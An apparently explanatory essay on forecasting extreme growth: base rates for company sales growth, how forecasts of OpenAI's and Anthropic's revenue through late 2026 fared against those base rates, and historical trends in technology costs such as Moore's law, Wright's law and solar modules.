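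Persistence from one year to the next can make extreme growth or decline over several years more likely. Moran and colleagues found that growth over four years looks much more like a bell curve than growth over one, with more than 99% of cases in the bell-shaped region. But the remaining extremes were larger than four independent years could produce. They attribute this to good, bad or volatile periods carrying over from year to year, so that some companies grow or shrink much more than they would if each year's growth were independent, as in Gibrat's model.

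### The record for companies of OpenAI's size

Mauboussin and Callahan compared OpenAI's projected sales growth with that of 2,229 US public companies over five-year periods, so their comparison measures both how rare such growth is and whether it lasts. Their sample has 18,897 periods between 1950 and 2024, each beginning with a company's sales at $2–5 billion in 2024 dollars. Sales grew by an average of 7.0% a year, with a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points. OpenAI's projected growth of 108% a year is 101 points, or about 9.5 standard deviations, above that average.

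America Online came closest to the projection, at 103% a year from 1997 to 2001. It did so by merging in early 2001 with Time Warner, whose sales were more than five times its own. In their follow-up report, Mauboussin and Callahan found that most of the companies with the 25 fastest five-year records had grown mainly through mergers and acquisitions. About half of the records came from the 1990s. The companies from this century, including Alphabet, Block and Tesla, relied more on their own growth. If OpenAI has to reach its target without a giant merger, counting the fastest past records overstates how often companies have done something similar.

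The original calculation adjusted companies' starting sales for inflation but not their growth rates, which seems the right comparison for a forecast that isn't adjusted for inflation. The follow-up used an updated sample of 19,264 periods running to 2025. Removing inflation from growth in that sample lowers the average from 6.9% to 3.7% a year but the standard deviation only from 11.1 to 10.6 points, so OpenAI's original projection remains about as extreme. OpenAI had meanwhile raised its projection for 2029 to $184 billion, which implies growth of 118% a year. Without removing inflation from growth, the original projection is 9.1 standard deviations above average and the new one is 10.0.

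Readers also asked whether OpenAI should be compared only with technology companies. In the 1,610 periods for information technology companies, average growth was lower than in the full sample, at 6.1%, but the standard deviation was higher, at 13.3 points. The original projection is 7.7 standard deviations above that average. For software companies alone, with 350 periods, it is about 7 above. Mauboussin and Callahan attribute the wish for a narrower class to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that a specific event is likelier than a more general one that includes it. They are right that no subset can contain a faster company than the full sample does, but a forecaster wants the chance of extreme growth *given* that a company makes software, and that can be higher than the chance for companies in general.

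The standard deviation has also changed over time. After inflation, it was 5.4 points for periods beginning in the 1950s, 12.6 in the 1990s and 10.2 in the 2010s. It depends on company size too, though less than the rule for one-year growth would suggest. Mauboussin and Callahan found 9.6 points for companies starting with $8–12 billion in sales, whereas scaling down from the $2–5 billion group with that rule's −0.20 power would give about 8.5.

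Gibrat and most later researchers measured growth in logarithms. On that scale, OpenAI's projection is roughly 7 standard deviations above the average instead of 9.5, assuming the usual approximation for converting the spread of past growth to logarithms holds.

### How much the tail decides

To turn standard deviations into a probability, a forecaster must also choose the shape of the distribution. The table compares the actual record with the results for normal, Laplace and Student's t (3 degrees of freedom) distributions, all with an assumed mean of 7.0% and standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points.

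| Shape | Chance of growing 55–60% a year | Chance of growing 108% or more | Expected cases of 108% or more in 18,897 periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 3 in a million | 1 in 10²¹ | practically 0 |
| Laplace | 4 in 10,000 | 7 in 10 million | 0.01 |
| Student (3 degrees of freedom) | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 4.6 |
| Actual record | about 10 in 10,000 | no cases | 0 cases |

Growth of 55–60% a year is common enough to test the curves. The record has roughly 19 such periods, and a normal curve would make even one unlikely. The Laplace and Student curves both predict fewer than occurred, though far more than the normal curve does. Some of these companies presumably grew this fast through mergers, but it would take an implausible number of mergers to make the normal curve fit.

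At 108% a year, the evidence points the other way, since the Student curve predicts four or five cases and there were none. If all the periods were independent, the chance of seeing none would be about 1%. But each company appears in eight or nine periods on average, and two periods that start a year apart share four years of growth, so one spurt can produce more than one case. A company that grows steadily at 108% can start at most two periods before its sales leave the $2–5 billion range. If every spurt produced two cases, the chance of seeing none would be about 10%, and higher still if spurts bunch together in booms such as the 1990s.

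A Student curve with 4 degrees of freedom has a slightly lighter tail and fits the absence of cases more easily. It predicts 1.7 cases, which gives an almost one in five chance of seeing none, even if the periods are independent. So the data rule out the bell curve but don't establish a tail as heavy as that of the curve with 3 degrees of freedom, and plausible estimates of the chance of OpenAI's projection differ by a factor of hundreds.

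The shape of the tail also determines how much evidence a forecaster should need to change their mind. A forecaster who starts from the normal curve would reach even odds only after seeing evidence about 10²¹ times as likely if OpenAI is going to meet its projection as if it isn't. The evidence would have to be about 1.4 million times as likely for a forecaster who starts from the Laplace curve, and about 4,000 times as likely for one who starts from the Student curve with 3 degrees of freedom. OpenAI's sales of $13.1 billion in 2025, up about 255% in a year, are evidence of this kind, although one year is a fifth of the forecast period.

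Heavy tails also make the choice of reference class less important. Comparing the projection with software companies instead of all companies moves it from 9.5 standard deviations to 7. That makes it about a billion times more likely under a normal curve, but only about two and a half times more likely under the Student curve with 3 degrees of freedom.

### Rules for events that have never happened

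A forecaster could also avoid choosing a curve and just count cases. The obvious estimate is then zero, because none of the 18,897 periods reached 108%. But Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability by the strength of the evidence, so a forecaster who starts at zero stays there whatever happens. Mauboussin and Callahan mention two common rules that give a small positive number instead:

- **1/(N+2)**, where N is the number of cases observed. This is an estimate of the chance. It comes from treating every possible chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand and then observing N cases without the event. Here it gives 1 in 18,899, or about 0.005%.
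- **3/N**. This is an upper limit. If the true chance were 3/N, a forecaster would see no cases in N independent trials only about 5% of the time. Here it gives about 0.016%.

The estimate is about 70 times the Laplace curve's figure. The Student curve's figure of 0.024% is above the upper limit, which reflects the mismatch between the four or five cases predicted and the none observed.

Both rules depend only on the number of cases, so they assign the same chance to growth of 108% a year, just above America Online's 103%, as to growth of 1,000% a year. A fitted curve does account for how far an event lies beyond the record, but only by assuming the shape of the tail where there are no data.

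Both rules also treat the periods as independent. A cautious forecaster could count the 2,229 companies instead of the periods, which raises the estimate to about 0.045% (1 in 2,231) and the upper limit to about 0.13% (1 in 743). The Student curve's figure is well below that limit.

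## How have base rates fared against the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic?

Forecasters publicly applied both defaults to OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, before the companies had earned most of their revenue. The companies' growth is therefore an ongoing test of both.

### Two forecasts made in advance

In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI examined OpenAI's plan to raise its yearly revenue from $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2028. The plan required growth of 2.3× in 2026, 2× in 2027 and 1.6× in 2028. Epoch AI searched the past fifty years for US companies that had grown similarly, leaving out those that grew mainly through mergers.

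OpenAI's growth up to then had precedents. Google, Uber, the vaccine maker Moderna and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy had each increased their annual revenue from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in three years. But no company had grown from there to $100 billion at a similar pace. Epoch AI found seven US companies that had grown from about $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, at a median rate of 1.3× a year. The fastest of them, Tesla and Meta, took seven years. Outside the US, TikTok's owner ByteDance took five.

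Very few companies had more than doubled their revenue even once from a base above $10 billion. Nvidia did it two years running. Gilead went from $11 billion in 2013 to $25 billion in 2014 because of a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere went from $16 billion in 2021 to $33 billion in 2022, when gas prices spiked. Revenue at Gilead and Cheniere then levelled off and fell over the next two years. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI would probably miss its target, but that reaching $50 billion in 2028 would still be impressive.

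The search relied heavily on AI models, with spot checks by hand, so it may have missed some candidates. The choice of thresholds also matters. Nvidia took eight years to grow from $10 billion to $100 billion, but almost all of that growth came in two years, starting from about $28 billion.

Early in 2026, Epoch AI extrapolated the revenue growth of both companies. Since each reached $1 billion in run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), Anthropic had grown 10× a year and OpenAI 3.4×. If those rates held, Anthropic would pass OpenAI by the middle of 2026. Epoch AI called this an aggressive way to forecast, because growth that fast often slows and both companies expected a slower 2026. Anthropic's growth had already dropped to 7× a year since July 2025. One reader commented that growth of 3× to 5× was much more likely, and that Anthropic would be lucky to match OpenAI by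 the end of the year.

### Revenue through November 2026

Neither company published regular accounts during most of this period, so the record comes largely from announcements and leaks. For Anthropic, the early run rates below come from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* and Fortune (2026). The latest come from *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026), which draws on the documents for Anthropic's share offering. For OpenAI, the main sources are PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) and *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) fills most of the gaps.

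| Date | OpenAI run rate | Anthropic run rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July–August 2025 | $13 billion | $4 billion |
| End of 2025 | about $21 billion | $9 billion |
| Early April 2026 | about $25 billion | $30 billion |
| May 2026 | no figure | $47 billion |
| End of July to mid-August 2026 | over $40 billion | $65 billion |
| End of September 2026 | about $50 billion | about $71 billion |
| End of October 2026 | no figure | $81 billion |
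| End of November 2026 | about $50 billion | no figure |

Epoch AI's You and Bye added the two companies' run rates together. The total was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. It grew at an annual pace of 3.1×, then 4.7×, then 7.5×. Growth lasted longer than the historical record suggested, and it sped up as the companies got bigger.

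You and Bye suggest that AI agents for writing software became useful enough around late 2025, when Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model, to set off a new wave of spending. They compare this with the launch of ChatGPT, which took OpenAI from about $28 million in revenue in 2022 to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, before growth slowed to 3× in 2024. If coding agents follow the same course, the surge of early 2026 was a one-off, though there may be more surges if AI crosses further thresholds, such as agents that can automate office work outside programming.

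Anthropic's growth began to slow in the second half of 2026. Its actual sales were about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, so quarterly growth fell from about 144% to 47% (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It added $6.8 billion of revenue in the second quarter and about $5.4 billion in the third, the first time on record that it had added less than in the quarter before (Cape Fear Advisors 2026, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*).

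OpenAI's slowdown was sharper. Forlini cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's expectations. The report attributed this partly to a poor reception for GPT-6.2.

### Scoring the forecasts

Each forecast starts from a company's run rate at the end of 2025 and applies one of three growth rates for ten months: the median rate of Epoch AI's seven fast growers, Gilead's rate in its best year, or the company's own trend as measured by Epoch AI. The last row assumes that OpenAI's October run rate was $50 billion, since it was about that in September and again in November.

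| Growth rule, applied to the end of October 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3× a year | $26 billion | $11 billion | $37 billion |
| 2.3× a year | $42 billion | $18 billion | $60 billion |
| 3.4× for OpenAI, 10× for Anthropic | $58 billion | $61 billion | about $120 billion |
| Reported | about $50 billion | $81 billion | about $131 billion |

The median rule fails badly for both companies, even though its median comes from some of the most successful companies in history. The rule based on Gilead's best year does reasonably well for OpenAI, missing by $8 billion, the same amount as the trend but in the other direction. For Anthropic, even that rule gives less than a quarter of the actual figure.

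Forecasting a gradual slowdown, which seemed natural beforehand, did no better. You and Bye describe growth falling from 3× a year to 2×, then to 50%, then to the 20–30% of mature technology companies. If the combined run rate had grown 2× in 2025 and at a 50% annual pace in 2026, it would have been about $17 billion by August. It was actually $105 billion, six times as much.

Extrapolation came within about 10% of the combined total, partly because its $8 billion overestimate for OpenAI offset some of its $20 billion underestimate for Anthropic. By the end of November, OpenAI's trend pointed to about $64 billion, but the actual figure was $50 billion. Growth at Gilead's rate gave $45 billion, so the best year in the historical record has become a better guide for OpenAI than the company's own trend. OpenAI's internal plan was close to the trend, at about $62 billion if $50 billion was 20%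 short of it.

Extrapolation also roughly predicted when Anthropic would pass OpenAI. This happened in early April, somewhat sooner than Epoch AI's trend lines implied and long before the sceptical commenter expected. But the forecast depends on which past period the forecaster extends. At the 7× pace Anthropic had kept since July 2025, its run rate would have been $46 billion in October. If it kept tripling every quarter, as it did in the first quarter of 2026, it would pass $700 billion by the end of the year. Choosing the period is like choosing a reference class, and here the choice changed the forecast far more than it would have for an ordinary company.

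Growth of this kind does slow, as base rates implied. From August to the end of October, the combined run rate rose by about a quarter, an annual pace of roughly 2.5×, which is slower than in 2024. This only partly supports base rates, because a forecast of slower growth with no date eventually comes true for almost anything. Whether growth slowed in 2026 also depends on the measure. The combined run rate grew about 4.4× in the first ten months of 2026, against about 4.6× in all of 2025, so growth for the full year may still match 2025.

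The monthly figures are also noisy. Anthropic's run rate went from $65 billion at the end of July to about $71 billion two months later, an annual pace of only 1.7×. In October alone it rose by 14%, a pace of nearly 5× a year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had expected a rebound. His *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) attributed the weak third quarter to a strong rival model from OpenAI and customers' dislike of several Anthropic models, and mentioned claims that usage dips in the summer. A forecaster could have concluded from August and September alone that Anthropic's growth had returned to normal, or from October alone that it hadn't slowed much.

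### What has to happen next

OpenAI's sales have so far grown faster than the steady 108% a year implied by its projection of $145 billion in 2029. At that pace, sales would have been $16 billion in 2026 and $33 billion in 2027. Interpolating between the reported run rates gives roughly $36 billion for 2026, about a year ahead of that pace.

This makes the remaining task much easier than the original one. To go from $50 billion to $145 billion, OpenAI needs to grow 51% a year until about mid-2029, a little over two and a half years. The period ends in mid-2029 because $145 billion is a full year's sales, which for a growing company are close to its run rate in the middle of that year. With three full years, OpenAI would need 43% a year. To reach its raised target of $184 billion by mid-2029, it needs about 66% a year.

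Tesla's and Meta's revenue grew an average of 39% a year on the way from $10 billion to $100 billion, and ByteDance's grew 58%. In Chan and colleagues' records, the fastest-growing 2% of large companies grew at least 48% in one year, but only at least 28% a year over five. OpenAI needs to sustain for over two years a pace that is very rare at its size, but other companies have done comparable things. Judging by the base rate, the target is now unlikely, whereas a year ago it looked close to impossible.

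OpenAI also has to restart growth after two months without any. It expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year, and according to Forlini it is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target valuation. But it has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, and it says the run rate of its business sales doubled in the third quarter.

Cape Fear Advisors used Anthropic's offering documents to project the company's revenue for next year. If the third quarter's slowdown continues, revenue comes to about $82 billion. This matches a path on which quarterly growth keeps falling to about a third of its previous rate, from 47% to 15%, then 5%, then under 2%. Every growth rate the firm measured from Anthropic's history gives $193 billion or more.

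That calculation dates from late October, before Anthropic published its $81 billion run rate. A full quarter at October's level would bring in about $20 billion, 19% more than the third quarter, so Anthropic would beat the 15% step even with no growth in November and December. After that, the low path is nearly flat. If Anthropic's run rate instead averages about 25% higher in 2027 than it was in October, its annual sales will have grown from under $10 billion to $100 billion in two years. ByteDance, the fastest company Epoch AI found, took five years to do the same.

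### What the revenue figures leave out

A run rate is less reliable than a year's sales. Anthropic multiplies the usage fees of the latest 28 days by 13 and adds its monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12, so one strong month raises the result a lot. The company cautions that nobody outside it has verified the figure, that holidays can distort it and that its growth will slow, possibly sharply. Third-quarter sales multiplied by four come to $68 billion, well below the October run rate of $81 billion, partly because sales grew between the two periods. Anthropic's sales in the first nine months of 2026 were $33.2 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

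Leaked run rates can be very inaccurate. On September 29, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gave $50 billion. The *Financial Times* blamed a miscalculation for the earlier number, according to *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026). The first figure implied that OpenAI had grown 3.3× in nine months, while the corrected figure gives 2.4×. Errors of this size are a reason to treat the noise in leaked figures as heavy-tailed and to give a surprising figure less weight.

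The two companies also count revenue differently. When customers buy access to a model through a cloud provider, OpenAI records only its own share as revenue, while Anthropic records the full price and counts the provider's share as an expense. This makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI. In April, Anthropic's run rate was $30 billion and OpenAI's was about $25 billion. Under OpenAI's method, that lead would have disappeared if cloud providers kept more than a sixth of Anthropic's total. By October, they would have had to keep almost two-fifths to erase the lead. The accounting difference affects growth rates only if the share of sales going through cloud providers changes, which may well have happened as business customers became more important.

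Some of each company's growth comes at the expense of the other. You and Bye's combined series removes most of this effect, so it is a better test than either company alone. Competition from other companies still affects it. Google's newest model is gaining users, according to Forlini, and price cuts and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The research firm Exponential View put the run rate of all generative AI at about $175 billion in June 2026.

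### Surges that collapsed, and the problem of selection

Companies have grown this fast before and then stopped. During the pandemic, the video-call company Zoom briefly doubled its revenue every quarter from a run rate above $1 billion, and Moderna's revenue rose 2.5× in one quarter of 2021 from a run rate of about $7 billion. Growth at both collapsed when the emergency demand passed. The surge at the gas exporter Cheniere ended when gas prices fell.

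Moderna and Zoom are weak comparisons for AI companies, which have grown by making better products and not because of an outside shock. Gilead is a closer comparison. Its growth also came from a much better product, but it ended within a couple of years because a drug that cures a disease leaves fewer patients to treat. That limit doesn't obviously apply to AI agents, since businesses can keep buying them and can buy more as they improve. The number of Anthropic customers paying at least $100,000 rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in a year, which suggests that the growth didn't depend on a handful of buyers. But these customers pay largely by usage, which can drop quickly.

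Analysts study OpenAI and Anthropic because they are outliers. In April 2026, just after Anthropic had more than tripled its run rate in a quarter, Axios looked for any company, in any industry or era, that had grown as fast from a similar size, and found none. A company picked at such a moment would usually look less extreme later through regression to the mean alone.

Extrapolation also looks more reliable than it is when judged only on the companies that grew fastest. According to You and Bye, every other company devoted to developing AI models, including Mistral and the Chinese labs, had a run rate below $1 billion when last measured. A 2023 forecast that AI developers in general would grow tenfold a year would have been wrong about most of them. This problem affects the October 2025 forecast for OpenAI less, because Epoch AI made it before the outcome was known. But that forecast didn't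 cover Anthropic, whose growth was the bigger surprise.

### Revenue and AI progress

Revenue is the product of how many people use AI, how much they use it and what they pay per unit of use, and each can change without any change in what the models can do. A price cut can lower revenue even when the model is better, and a customer who switches from OpenAI to Anthropic moves revenue between them without making AI more capable. OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn is therefore weak evidence that AI progress slowed.

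Revenue also lags behind model improvements. You and Bye distinguish growth caused by better models from growth caused by diffusion, as more people and firms adopt what already exists. They expect that if models stopped improving tomorrow, revenue would keep rising for some time, so fast revenue growth in 2027 could coexist with stalled research. Steady improvement in ability can also produce a sudden jump in sales once it makes a product worth paying for, which is roughly what You and Bye think happened with coding agents.

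Cape Fear Advisors notes that models released in the six months to the end of September accounted for over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. This could mean that customers pay for new abilities, or only that they switch to the latest version of a service they would have bought anyway.

Revenue is more useful for judging how much AI matters economically. In October 2025 Epoch AI made a rough, speculative estimate that near-term AI products could earn OpenAI about $220 billion a year. It assumed that these products would raise productivity by 10% on work that people can do remotely, which it put at about a fifth of a $110 trillion world economy, and that OpenAI could capture a tenth of the gain. By August 2026, less than a year later, the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion.

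If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but it shows that growth has to slow or the economy has to change enormously by the early 2030s. That limit is too distant to settle whether OpenAI's revenue reaches $145 billion in 2029.

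## Do technologies keep their own pace of improvement?

Revenue measures how fast a technology improves only indirectly, and companies are a poor guide to whether the improvement will last. The costs of earlier technologies, some of which researchers have tracked for decades, are a more direct reference class. Several teams have used these records for hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available in a past year and comparing it with what happened.

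### Moore's law as a forecasting method

Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more generally for the claim that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage every year, which is trend extrapolation applied to costs.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested it on 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and milk. They worked with y, the natural logarithm of the cost after inflation:

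y this year = y last year + μ + shock

Here μ, the drift, is the technology's own average change per year. A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls about 10% a year, and a drift of −0.50 means it falls about 39%. The shocks come from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation K. This model is called a random walk with drift. Each shock shifts the cost in all later years, so if a shortage raises the cost this year, the forecast starts from the higher cost and falls at the usual rate.

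To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond took the average of the last m yearly changes and extended it from the latest cost. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- **Future shocks.** Each year adds a shock with variance K², so τ years add τK².
- **A wrong drift.** An average of m changes has variance K²/m. The forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ² and gives τ²K²/m.

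The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same m changes, and an estimate that happens to be too low makes the errors look larger in comparison. A factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3) allows for this. In units of K², the expected squared error is therefore

mean squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

For a forecast four years ahead, this gives:

| Yearly changes in the record (m) | Future shocks (τ) | Wrong drift (τ²/m) | Correction factor | Mean squared error | Typical error (square root) |
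| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 4 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 11.1 | 3.3 K |
| 15 | 4 | 1.07 | 1.17 | 5.9 | 2.4 K |
| Unlimited | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 K |

Transistors had a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24. A four-year forecast of their cost is typically off by a factor of 2.2 when it is based on six changes, and by a factor of 1.8 when it is based on fifteen. At that drift, the cost falls to about a seventh over the four years, so even the short record gives a useful forecast.

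Many of the series that forecasters use for AI are even shorter. With only three yearly changes, the correction factor divides by zero and the expected squared error is infinite. Monthly data avoid this by providing 36 changes for estimating K, but they hardly improve the estimate of the drift, which depends only on the first and last points of the record. With three years of data and a four-year horizon, the drift term is 16/3, or about 5.3, which is larger than the contribution of future shocks.

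The formula also assumes that the drift never changes, so it accounts only for random departures from a steady trend and errors in estimating that trend.

### How the forecasts did

Real records do contain changes in trend, so Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on them. From every possible starting year, they used the latest six years of data (m = 5) to forecast each later year, up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's own K so that they could pool errors from technologies as different as beer and transistors.

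The errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was roughly twice the predicted value. Farmer and Lafond could match the errors by assuming that part of each year's shock carries over into the next year. With this adjustment, the typical error for transistors rises from a factor of 2.2 to about 3.1 with six changes, and from 1.8 to about 2.3 with fifteen.

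Two other results suggest that technologies improve more steadily than companies grow. Company growth has heavy tails, but Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails in their forecast errors for technologies. Their forecasts also improved as they used longer records, up to 16 past changes. They couldn't test longer records because too few of their series had them. If the underlying rates changed often, old data would have made the forecasts worse.

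The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, so improvement may slow at long horizons, but few of the series are long enough to test this.

### Wright's law

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed a different rule for the cost of airplanes. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles. The usual explanation is that producers learn by doing.

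*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six such rules on 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. A rule that combined Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that the team dropped it from the final comparison.

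The two laws give similar forecasts because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every three years, a cost that falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling also falls by that percentage every three years. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) also found that the two laws gave similar forecasts for 51 technologies. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, even though they gave it the actual future production figures, which a forecaster wouldn't have.

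In their data, the cost of solar modules fell by 23% with each doubling of cumulative production, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.38. Log production grew by 0.318 a year, and multiplying the two gives a fall in log cost of 0.121 a year, the same as the measured trend.

The two laws give different forecasts when production growth changes. If the growth of cumulative solar production halved, costs would fall by about 6% a year under Wright's law but still by about 12% under Moore's law. A forecaster who trusts Wright's law would therefore expect progress to slow when production growth slows. But falling costs could also cause production to grow, since cheaper products sell more. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer later studied American military production in the Second World War, when demand didn't depend on price in the usual way. They attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to experience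 and half to the passage of time.

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) examined performance instead of cost, using 1.74 million records of electronic components to follow the best products on the market. For 204 measures of performance, adding information about rival manufacturers and the range of products on sale did not improve forecasts based on the frontier's history.

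They also found that progress comes in steps. Among 29 measures they examined more closely, about 78% of the episodes of substantial progress lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with such an advance, the first year supplied 79% of the total gain on average, compared with the third it would have supplied under steady progress. Some of this difference is regression to the mean, because the windows were chosen to start with a big gain. Still, a technology with a steady long-run rate can have one year of large gains followed by two flat ones, and neither the large gain nor the flat years are good evidence that its rate has changed.

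### Each technology's own rate

Farmer and Lafond open their paper by comparing how the costs of three sources of electricity have changed. Adjusted for inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890, and its price has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no trend. Nuclear power has become two to three times as expensive since the first commercial plants of the 1950s. Solar modules fell from about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars, a factor of more than 2,300.

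These differences reflect how each technology is produced. Coal is a mined commodity, and Farmer and Lafond note that oil, gas and more than a hundred minerals have similarly flat long-run prices. Factories make solar modules in huge numbers, so they can use a better process in the next batch. Nuclear plants have many parts that interact in ways engineers find hard to predict. The researcher Abhishek Malhotra told the energy newsletter Volts that builders discover many of the problems only during construction.

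A single average rate would be a poor forecast for most technologies. Across the 53 that Farmer and Lafond studied, the mean drift is about −0.11 a year and the median about −0.07. Over ten years, the mean drift implies that cost falls by a factor of 3, whereas the transistor's own drift implies a factor of nearly 150. The mean would also have milk's cost falling by two-thirds, when its own trend implies about 18%. Solar modules, with a drift of −0.10, happened to be close to the mean, so the average would have forecast their costs well.

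The shrinkage formula for normal distributions gives a rough idea of how much weight to give the average drift. Drifts across the 53 technologies have a standard deviation of about 0.15. The estimate of one technology's drift has variance K²/m, where K is the standard deviation of its yearly changes and m is the number of changes observed. For transistors, an estimate based on 15 changes would therefore keep about 85% of its distance from the mean, and one based on six changes would keep about 70%. If shocks carry over between years, these figures drop to about 75% and 54%. By comparison, a company keeps only about a quarter to a third of its lead in sales growth from one year to the next.

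### The base rate for a new technology

A new technology has no record of improvement, so its forecaster needs to know how fast technologies usually improve. Improvement rates have been measured directly for only a few dozen technologies. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) estimates the rest from patents.

Singh and colleagues sorted 97% of the US patents in their data, granted from 1976 to 2015, into 1,757 technologies. For each technology, they measured how central its patents were in the citation network, meaning how often a patent lies on the paths that connect other inventions. Among 30 technologies with measured performance, those with more central patents had improved faster. They fitted an equation to these 30 and applied it to the other technologies.

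The average estimated improvement rate was 19% a year, but most technologies improved more slowly. More than 60% improved by less than 12.5% a year, and about 83% by less than 25%. The slowest, a group of devices for removing hair and wrinkles, improved by 1.9% a year. Only 201 technologies, or 11%, improved faster than computer chips, whose estimated rate was 36.5% a year.

Improvement rates have a heavy tail. Singh and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fitted best, but even this curve underestimates the number of extreme cases. It implies that about five technologies improve by 142% a year or more, but their list has 20.

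All 20 involve software. Of the 174 technologies in the broad category of computers and communications, 106 improved faster than chips. A forecaster who knows only that a technology is new should expect it to improve by about 12% a year, the median of the fitted curve, but one who knows that it is a computing technology should expect several times that. The choice of reference class matters because technologies of the same kind improve at similar rates.

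The number of patents, a rough measure of research effort, explained only about 2% of the variation. The software figures are less certain than the others because researchers have rarely measured software performance over long periods. The software estimates therefore rely almost entirely on the link between patents and progress found in other technologies.

### Solar power and the slowdown that didn't come

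Energy forecasters had decades of data on falling solar module costs and still expected the decline to slow. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, write that most energy-economy models have overestimated the cost of renewable energy and underestimated how much of it people would build. pv magazine's *US studies show 2050 cost forecasts for solar, wind and batteries* describes a review of published projections for the cost of building a large solar plant. About half of the projections for 2050 were no lower than the 2023 cost of about $500 per kilowatt of capacity, and some were 30% higher.

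In 2021 Meng, Way and colleagues compared cost forecasts for six energy technologies with the actual costs. According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, costs fell faster than either the experts or the trend extrapolations had predicted. The extrapolations did at least project that costs would keep falling.

The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that there is a social reason for the experts' caution. Those who predict an 80% fall in price in ten years "risk getting laughed out of the room", even though this has already happened with solar power. Experts also had reason to doubt because prices sometimes rose. Solar modules became more expensive for several years in the 2000s as materials ran short, and again in 2021, when the price of polysilicon, a key ingredient, went up. Someone looking only at those years could have concluded that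 the downward trend had ended.

Forecasts of how much solar power people would use have been both too high and too low. In 2014 the International Energy Agency published a high-renewables scenario in which solar panels supply 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. Farmer and Lafond extended the growth trend and got 20% of all *energy* by 2027. Solar supplied about 7% of electricity in 2024, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so the extrapolation was far too high. But solar output has recently doubled about every three years, and if that continues, solar will reach the agency's 2050 share by about 2030.

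Farmer and Lafond warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth. A module's cost can fall by 10% a year for a very long time before it nears zero, but a share of the energy supply cannot exceed 100%.

### Two trends that broke

The cruising speed of passenger aircraft rose for decades and then levelled off. The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, cruised at about 330 km/h. The Boeing 707 cruised at about 900 km/h in 1958, an increase of almost 5% a year. Airliners still cruise at about 900 km/h, but they would now fly at roughly 20,000 km/h if that growth had continued.

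Airliner speeds levelled off mainly because air resistance, and with it the fuel bill, rises steeply near the speed of sound, which is about 1,060 km/h at cruising height. Concorde flew at about twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land. Engineers could build a faster airliner, but few passengers would pay what it cost to run.

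Growth in processor clock speed, the number of basic steps a chip performs per second, slowed more abruptly. Intel's Pentium ran at 60 MHz in 1993 and its Pentium 4 at 3.8 GHz in late 2004, an increase of more than 40% a year. At 40% a year, chips would have reached about 3,000 GHz by 2024. The fastest desktop processors that year briefly reached about 6 GHz, so growth since 2004 had averaged between 2% and 3% a year.

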